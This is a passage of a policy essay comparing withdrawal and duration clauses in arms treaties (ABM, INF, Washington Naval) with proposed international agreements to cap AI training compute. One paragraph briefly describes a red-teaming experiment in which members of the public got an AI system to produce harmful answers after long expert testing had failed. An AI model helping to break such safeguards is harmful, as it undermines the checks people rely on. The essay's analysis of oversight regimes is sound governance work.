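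The decision also had older causes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day the Earth Didn't Stand Still*, the Bush administration had wanted to leave the treaty since taking office in January 2001. The Clinton administration had tried to amend it to allow a limited national missile defence, but Russia had refused. Supporters of missile defence had pressed for withdrawal even earlier. In the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker recalls that in 1995 the foundation's study group recommended overturning the treaty. The attacks probably made withdrawal easier to justify, but the Bush administration wanted defences that the treaty prohibited and would probably have withdrawn anyway.

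Putin responded the same day in a statement attached to the *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001). He called the decision mistaken but accepted that the treaty gave the United States a right to withdraw in exceptional circumstances. He said the decision did not threaten Russia, which had long had effective means of overcoming missile defences. He also said that the United States had "persistently proposed" withdrawing together and that Russia had declined. The other naval powers had likewise declined when Japan made the same request in 1934. Tokyo and Washington may both have sought joint withdrawal to avoid taking the blame alone.

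The six months' notice produced an agreement on long-range warheads but not on missile defence. Putin wanted further warhead cuts put into a legal text, and on 24 May 2002 he and Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (the Moscow Treaty), which limited each country to 2,200. The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), Bush said the task was now to build effective defences against limited attacks. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended.

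### Russia's answer, in 2002 and in 2018

Russia had tried to deter the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. START II, signed in 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads. It had its own withdrawal clause, and the law by which the Russian parliament approved it, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II. Governments usually decide what counts as extraordinary when they want to leave a treaty, but Russia did so beforehand so that Washington would know Russia might leave START II in response.

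The loss of START II turned out to matter little. On 14 June 2002, Russia declared that the treaty no longer bound it. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considers the step mostly symbolic because START II had never entered into force and the new treaty had effectively replaced it. Many Russian politicians had disliked START II. Russia relied heavily on missiles with several warheads and, under START II, would have had to build many new single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States. It could now keep some of its old SS-18s longer.

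The Bush administration was not concerned either, even though Bush's father had called such missiles "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". The Arms Control Association noted that the end of the ABM Treaty drew little comment. The association suggested that Moscow may have been calm partly because it did not expect the United States to deploy a national missile defence soon.

On 1 March 2018, nearly 16 years later, Putin presented a different response. TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* reports that he described years of intensive work on new weapons since the American withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* lists what he announced:

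- Sarmat, a large intercontinental missile with several warheads;
- Avangard, a glide vehicle that can change course at very high speed;
- Kinzhal, an air-launched hypersonic missile;
- a nuclear-powered cruise missile;
- an undersea drone with intercontinental range.

Brookings said at the time that New START would limit Sarmat, but that neither New START nor the INF Treaty would cover the other four weapons. Russia later accepted that New START covered the missiles carrying Avangard.

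Those who think the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty had little effect can cite warhead and interceptor numbers. Russia and the United States kept cutting their deployed warheads until New START's limits took full effect in 2018. By then the United States had 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, though the treaty would have banned using them to defend the whole country. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) goes further and rejects the idea that missile defence drives arms races. It quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union to have considerably more offensive weapons than it otherwise would have. It also cites an analyst who says the treaty freed Soviet money for missiles by sparing the country an expensive contest in a field where the Americans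 led.

The opposing view is that the withdrawal did its harm later. Military planners worry about what a rival could build over decades, and without the treaty Russia had no assurance that the United States would not expand from 44 interceptors to several hundred. In 2025 Trump ordered a much larger defence, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden. Later called Golden Dome, it was meant to stop attacks from countries of comparable strength as well as from smaller states.

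Putin's speech supports this view, but he had an interest in blaming Washington, and in 2001 he had said that Russia faced no threat. Soviet engineers had also worked on gliding warheads in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force. The withdrawal probably gave Russia a strong reason to finance weapons that can evade defences, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. It does not seem to have caused a race to build more weapons. Much of the evidence appeared after 2012, when supporters of the withdrawal celebrated its tenth anniversary.

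### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty entered into force. The dispute that ended the treaty began a few years later.

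In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American intelligence officials said they thought Russia had hidden the violation by splitting the tests between two types of launcher. The INF Treaty let a country test a missile to any distance from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to the officials, Russia fired the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then fired it to shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of prohibited range.

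Russia denied this and gave the missile's range as 480 km. Its main accusation in return concerned the missile defence site that the United States had built in Romania after leaving the ABM Treaty. Russia argued that the launchers there could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and so broke the INF Treaty. The United States replied that the site lacked the equipment to fire them.

On 4 December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty, and the NATO allies endorsed its finding of a breach. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers what it said were the container and launcher of the disputed missile, the 9M729. The United States and other NATO members stayed away because a missile's container doesn't reveal its range. Washington wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and launchers under verification.

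The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and both it and Russia suspended the treaty. Putin told his ministers not to start new talks on the subject, so the notice period produced almost no negotiation. The notice period also did little to constrain the United States, because suspension had already freed it to develop missiles. On 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 km from the same general type of launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint seem more plausible, though it did not prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty.

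The INF withdrawal fits the supreme interests clause much better than the ABM withdrawal, because a party's secret deployment of the banned weapon bears directly on the treaty's subject matter. Later evidence has strengthened the American case. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine in the preceding months, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

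Still, the breach does not fully explain the decision or its timing, since the United States had known about it for years. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he also complained about China, which had never joined. The American commander in the Pacific had estimated in 2017 that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the treaty. Without the treaty, the United States could put such missiles in Asia too. This gave it a reason not to try very hard to save the treaty, in addition to the good legal reason to withdraw that the breach provided.

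Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of this range unless the United States did so first. NATO saw little value in the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The first American deployment came in April 2024, when the US Army took its Typhon launcher to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced plans to station long-range missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments. By the end of that year, Russia and Belarus said the Oreshnik was in service on Belarusian territory.

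The table compares the three notices. In every case, some government had done the preparatory work before the limits ended.

| | Washington Naval Treaty | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Japan, 29 December 1934 | United States, 13 December 2001 | United States, 2 February 2019 |
| End | 31 December 1936 | 13 June 2002 | 2 August 2019 |
| Talks during the notice period | A conference, which failed | A new treaty on offensive weapons | Almost none |
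| Breach alleged in leaving | None | None | Yes |
| Early step past the old limits | Japan lays down the *Yamato*, November 1937 | Work begins on silos in Alaska, 15 June 2002 | United States tests a cruise missile, 18 August 2019 |

### Exits from conventional arms treaties

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and left it in November 2023. The United States and its NATO allies then suspended their participation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

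### Does unlimited duration make a treaty last?

All three of these conventional treaties had unlimited terms, as the ABM and INF treaties did. An unlimited term may still help a treaty last longer. The ABM Treaty was in force for nearly 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31, compared with about 13 for the Washington treaty and 15 each for START I and New START, but five treaties are too few to support a general rule.

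A better argument for unlimited duration is that it shifts the burden onto the party that wants to leave. If the ABM Treaty had run for 15 years and then needed both governments' consent to continue, it would have come up for renewal in 1987. Reagan was then promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a large missile defence that included weapons in space. To keep the treaty, he would have had to sign an extension even though it stood in the way of his own programme. Because the treaty had no end date, it continued unless one party withdrew. His administration adopted a looser interpretation of it in 1985 but did not withdraw, and the treaty remained in force until 2002.

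The burden on a government that withdraws is more political than legal. American presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, although they need its consent to join one. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush over the ABM withdrawal, a federal judge dismissed the case. Hull in 1934 and Putin in 2001 both accepted that the other government had a right to withdraw. The government that ended the treaty still faced political damage, and the requests for a joint exit suggest that governments take this seriously.

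Even a small deterrent to leaving can matter over a long period, because a treaty of unlimited duration has to survive every change of government. Suppose each of two parties has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any four-year period, independently of the other. The treaty then has about a 90 percent chance of surviving each period and a 46 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If easier withdrawal raises each party's chance of leaving to 10 percent, the treaty's chance of lasting 30 years falls to about 21 percent.

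But the burden may encourage a government to cheat instead of leaving. Helfer argues that exit clauses that are too easy to use invite opportunism, while those that are too strict can lead to widespread violations when compliance proves more burdensome than expected. Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice, and by 2007 Putin was publicly complaining that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States while other countries acquired the missiles it banned. If the American account is right, Russia started testing the 9M729 the following year without giving notice of withdrawal. This let it develop the missile while the United States still observed the ban, and it left Washington to announce the treaty's end. Because the legal exit was easy, the political damage from using it and the advantage of keeping the other side bound probably did more than the notice requirement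 to make cheating attractive.

The Washington treaty had no early exit of this kind, which placed a heavier burden on a party that wanted to leave. Finke regards it as a relative success and contrasts it with the controversial exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. It held for its full minimum term despite strong opposition in the Japanese navy. But for most of that time all five governments wanted to save money on battleships, an advantage that a treaty drafter cannot count on.

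## Duration and exit clauses in proposed AI agreements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The companies carried on. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now favours slowing down, and thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The same objection applies to any fixed term, which only helps if people can do something useful before it ends.

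Several later proposals tie the end of a halt to a condition. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It accepts that nobody may ever solve the safety problem, in which case the ban would be permanent. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks AI companies to pace their work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable AI. To tell when that condition is met, someone would have to compare two kinds of progress that have no common unit.

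The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, consists of laws and institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years if governments carry them out properly. The plan defines superintelligence as AI that is much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Later phases would create a stable international system and then the science needed to keep advanced AI under human control. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique, describes the first phase as a 20-year moratorium and objects that the plan mostly leaves out enforcement and incentives. The 20-year figure looks more like an estimate of how long the measures would work than a term after which they would expire.

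### An unlimited halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further by drafting the articles of an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

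Their draft caps the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the cap to train. The draft also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous consensus. The United States and China would be its first and perhaps only members.

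Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. The council must call a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the NPT's five years because AI changes quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter still. As under the NPT, the conference would have no stated power to end the agreement.

A technical body may change the training thresholds unless the council vetoes the change, and the council can amend the agreement itself by consensus. The United States and China could therefore end the halt together, but neither could end it alone, and other parties could only make recommendations. The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead allowed any single party to block an amendment to the main articles, though a majority of a 15-member council could change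 the thresholds.

Article XV has no test for lifting the halt. In the discussion that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions:

- a strong field of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with several years of solved problems behind it;
- a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of dangerous AI;
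- an internationally monitored project that develops AI cautiously.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Meeting such conditions could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. Under their draft, governments that had prepared for a long halt could still decide later that a shorter one was acceptable. Extending a term that turned out to be too short would be harder, because the parties would have to agree again before the limits lapsed.

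### Five years, then a decision

Finke also assumes a compute cap but recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the cap would rise in steps as the world met them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

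The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke would instead impose the limits on the first day and set the conditions for removing them later, when the parties would have several years of evidence about how the limits affected safety research.

Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on nothing, but an agreement that "should end after 5 years" would presumably lapse. This is a form of positive renewal, and renewal could easily fail. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, 33 governments in all. If every government had to accept the conditions, and each had an independent 98 percent chance of doing so, the chance of unanimity would be about 51 percent. Finke suggests that a designated group of parties could decide for the rest if unanimity seems too unlikely.

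A deadlock would have the opposite effect under the MIRI draft, where the halt continues until the council agrees to loosen it. Delay would therefore help a government that wanted to keep the limits, whereas under Finke's agreement it could help one that wanted to be free of them.

The cap would also weaken over time. Finke accepts that AI would continue to improve under it as developers found better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap after five years could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start (3⁵). This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computing. Without restrictions on research, the parties to a five-year agreement would be deciding whether to loosen limits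 that had already become much less effective.

### How Finke rates the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, or desiderata:

- *accuracy*: how well the condition tracks the real risk, even if companies try to game it;
- *preservation of sovereignty*: whether a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks;
- *verifiability*: whether everyone can tell that the world has met the condition, and trust the evidence;
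- *precedent*: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
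| A joint worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but its expiry doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. The agreement's limits might then have to cover those preparations too, which would make them harder to enforce. Companies would also know exactly when to lobby governments against renewal.

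"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the world was ready, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent giving the council the decision. They could also require an AI system to pass a specific test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If an agreement had let the parties loosen limits once testers failed to break all ten, they could have done so too early, after the first result.

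Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and this order affects which condition looks best. Suppose a low rating scores 1, a medium 2 and a high 3. If the four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, one ahead of its nearest rivals. If the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and the fixed limit has only 19. The paper does not add up scores this way. It recommends a fixed term followed by preparedness conditions.

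The ratings are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. The table rates the precedent for "no condition at all" as medium, but the paper's text describes it as low. The absence of AI-related incidents gets a high rating for verifiability, although Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Both drafts let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events. They set different notice periods, mainly because they are concerned with different countries.

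Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could get enough chips to train a model at the cap and start building a data centre for them, and wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

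This calculation assumes that the parties notice the construction at once. If they discovered it after two months and gave notice the same day, the outsider's data centre would be ready two months before the parties were free of the limits. The parties would probably still be ahead, since they would already have large data centres and the outsider would need time to train its model. Finke warns that construction could become faster, but adds that a longer notice period might be possible if the parties could monitor or prevent the build-up of chips elsewhere. The paper recommends omitting the withdrawal clause if no outsider has a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

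The parties could not easily rely on general treaty law instead of such a clause. Finke suggests that an outsider's progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But that article covers changes the parties did not foresee, and Finke's paper already describes this possibility, so negotiators who had read it would have foreseen the change.

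Scher and colleagues are more worried about what the departing country will do. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must help the others ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it withdraws, the remaining parties could still respond to credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence with sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

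The withdrawal clause therefore lets a country leave the agreement but not resume what the agreement bans. Members may keep their chips under monitoring and use them to run existing AI models, so a country that left would be worse off in that respect than one that stayed. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find such demands on departing countries in earlier withdrawal clauses. They think the demands are necessary because one country's departure could lead others to follow it into a race.

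Critics have called these terms half-finished and doubted that any superpower would accept them. One of the drafters replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the exact terms, which would need a lot of negotiation. The drafter also argued that governments would negotiate such an agreement only if they were already very worried about superintelligence. Members would have access to chips, while countries that stayed out might be unable to get them or might have their AI projects disrupted. This reasoning seems more convincing for smaller countries than for the United States and China, which would have to lead the coalition and would be much harder to coerce.

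A departing country must place its chips under "Executive Council-approved control", but at first the council consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Article XV does not specify whether a departing member keeps its vote. If either country left, it could veto the arrangements for its own chips if it kept its vote; otherwise, its main rival would decide alone what happens to them.

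A government that left in order to build superintelligence would also be the least likely to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT, and they suggest some technical safeguards that negotiators could add:

- switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips;
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences;
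- data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them.

Even without these safeguards, the notice period would give the other parties some warning. If a country gave notice and then refused to give up its chips, the others would learn of its intentions while it was still a party and their inspectors, in principle, still had access.

### Does the unlimited draft have an exit plan?

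In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, names two international deals worth negotiating: the MIRI draft, which he calls Plan S, and Plan A, which would let AI development continue slowly under international control. Supporters of Plan A have objected that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. They want developers to build the strongest AI systems that people can still control and use them to speed up safety research, so that the restrictions could end sooner.

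The draft's defenders reply that its exit plan is the governing body, which can raise the limits once researchers can make a credible case that a more powerful system would be safe. They argue that any more specific test written now would be guesswork, and that people will know more when they have to decide. On this view, Plan A's exit plan is no better, since it also relies on somebody judging that the next step is safe.

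Supporters of Plan A answer that once the governing body starts approving new development, the world is more or less following Plan A anyway. They would accept evidence that people could control a system, even without being sure of its goals. Their stronger complaint is that the MIRI draft slows safety research by restricting work on capable models. They also doubt that a halt could last decades. One reports that such regimes often broke down in war games, and says only that researchers *might* need decades.

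Scher and colleagues argue that the first AI systems able to do research as well as people may be unable to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. They consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to solve alignment during a short pause. Defenders of the draft agreement add that safety researchers who needed more computing could ask the governing body for it.

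The defenders are right that the draft has a procedure for ending the halt, and the paper's last two stages are to prepare for superintelligence and then build it safely. But the procedure does not specify what evidence the council should consider sufficient, and it lets either the United States or China keep the restrictions in place. The complaint that the restrictions might slow safety research also matters for the draft's duration, because the suggested conditions for lifting the halt depend on progress in that research. Finke would also leave the conditions to a later body, but would give it five years to agree on them. Under that deadline, the limits may lapse before anyone has met the conditions, or even written them.

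### Waiting periods between models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes American legislation that sets a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

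The period would restart with each major new model, so the rule would restrict AI research for as long as models kept improving. Companies could continue that research in the meantime using their older models.

This may be why the estimated delay is fairly small. Lifland modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. It delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, but well below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international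 agreement.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that AI would go through six more generations after it began to improve itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months if each delayed the next generation for its full length.

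Anthropic's waiting period is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another voluntary commitment, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. A company could presumably abandon either commitment without the months of notice that both draft agreements require of governments.

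## Which treaty lessons carry over to AI restrictions

Both draft AI agreements borrow their withdrawal clauses from nuclear treaties, which some critics think are the wrong model. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the analogy. One is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Others are that AI is harder to detect, that private companies develop it, that experts disagree about its dangers, and that its progress is fast and uncertain.

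Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, for instance, that is worth knowing. Horowitz and Kahn have a good case against copying the NPT wholesale, but a lesson about end dates depends on only a few features of a treaty, such as how well the parties can foresee their interests. The earlier treaties suggest four such lessons:

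- a fixed term persuades doubtful states to sign;
- a renewal date gives restrained states leverage;
- an agreement should continue by default;
- unlimited duration does not stop parties from leaving.

### How quickly a compute cap weakens

A compute cap would become less effective much faster than the Washington treaty's tonnage limit did, because training methods keep improving and developers can train more capable models with the same compute. Battleship design also improved between 1922 and 1936, but it did not make a 35,000-ton ship thousands of times better.

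*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. It puts the test scores of 179 models on a single capability scale. It then uses three families of models, each trained in the same way at several sizes, to estimate how much extra computing contributes, and attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computing needed falls sixfold each year. If that continued for five years, a fixed cap on training compute would allow 6⁵, or about 7,800, times as much effective training compute as it did at the start.

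The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. The table applies several rates to the MIRI draft's two thresholds, 10²⁴ operations for the ban and 10²² for monitoring.

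| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap after 5 years | Time until 10²² operations achieve what 10²⁴ did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 13 times | 8.9 years |
| 3-fold (the estimate behind the MIRI draft) | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | About 7,800 times | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold (top of their range) | About 310 million times | 1.2 years |

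After 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, an unmonitored training run could produce a model that matches the largest one allowed on the first day. The MIRI draft also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At half its theoretical speed, such a cluster would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to perform 10²².

These figures may overstate the problem. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of training, and they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, so progress could be much slower if training runs could not grow.

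Other evidence suggests that progress could be faster than past trends. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI models complete half the time. They found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which would be a thousandfold increase over the three years between review conferences in the MIRI draft. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolations of METR's measure exceed what OpenAI and Google observe in their own work by factors of 33 and 41 at an 80 percent success rate. The trend also includes growth in computing power, which a cap would stop. Even if the true rate were much lower, a review every three years would probably be too slow.

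Negotiators therefore have to choose the term and the threshold together. If they will accept a tenfold rise in effective compute, a fixed cap can last about 15 months at the sixfold annual rate. A five-year term ending at the same level would require an initial cap about 780 times lower.

They could also cut the cap sixfold each year, which would hold its effect steady. But after five years the cap would be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which the unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could perform in under five hours. Inspectors could not enforce such a limit by watching data centres. A schedule set in advance could also be wrong. If the pace of progress doubled after two years, five years would bring as much progress as eight years at the old rate, and effective compute under a fixed cap would grow by a factor of 1.7 million.

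Limits on research, like those in the MIRI draft, could keep a cap effective for longer. Scher and colleagues add that progress sometimes comes in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

A limit could instead track what a model has learned. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. The proposal has a relaxation condition, since companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. A loss limit would automatically account for improvements in pretraining algorithms. But Kaplan notes that loss does not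 reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

### Companies, inspectors and two leading countries

Scher (2025) observes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build most AI. A government can carry out a missile treaty by giving orders to its own armed forces, but to carry out an AI agreement it has to control companies with a great deal of money at stake. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

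Companies also hold much of the evidence that governments would need when deciding whether to renew an agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. An AI agreement would need rules on access to such evidence well before its renewal date.

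Verification is easier for AI than for arms in some respects and harder in others. Scher notes that an H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 draws as much power as a town. He estimates that about three factories make the key component of nearly all AI chips, which would help inspectors track new chips. Small clusters are harder to find, and Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. He and his colleagues hope that interviews and whistleblowers would help, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

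NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat while the United States complies. Good inspections would reduce the need to trust China's intentions, so this objection is much stronger against limits on research, which are harder to verify, than against limits on large data centres. The calculations above suggest that an agreement lasting longer than a year or two would need both kinds of limit.

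Because few countries lead in AI, a treaty is easier to negotiate but needs all of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Would an end date win signatures?

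An end date makes a treaty more attractive to a government that fears being stuck with a bad bargain and expects to recover its freedom of action later. Governments would fear this at least as much with AI restrictions as Italy did with the NPT in 1967. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI's risks and benefits more quickly than in other policy areas, and therefore to want a way out.

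That freedom might be harder to recover after an AI agreement than after the NPT. If the NPT had ended after 25 years, Italy could have started a weapons programme from roughly the same position it was in when it joined. The United States would enter an AI agreement about seven months ahead of China, by the estimate Finke uses. If the cap held back training while ideas continued to spread, that lead could disappear before the agreement ended, and the United States would not regain it when the cap expired. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their agreement.

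China would have the opposite worry, that a cap might preserve America's advantage. According to a study Hatz describes, the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed because of a similar suspicion. The Soviet Union thought the plan would cement American dominance. An end date could reassure China that it was not accepting second place forever, and that might do more to win China's signature than America's.

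The NPT also needed signatures from dozens of governments with different doubts. An AI agreement mainly needs two, and its negotiators could ask each government what would persuade it to sign. If neither objected to an unlimited term, an end date would gain them little. A fixed term seems most useful if one government would refuse to sign without it, and even then a fixed cap might stop being effective before a five-year term ended.

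### Who would gain leverage?

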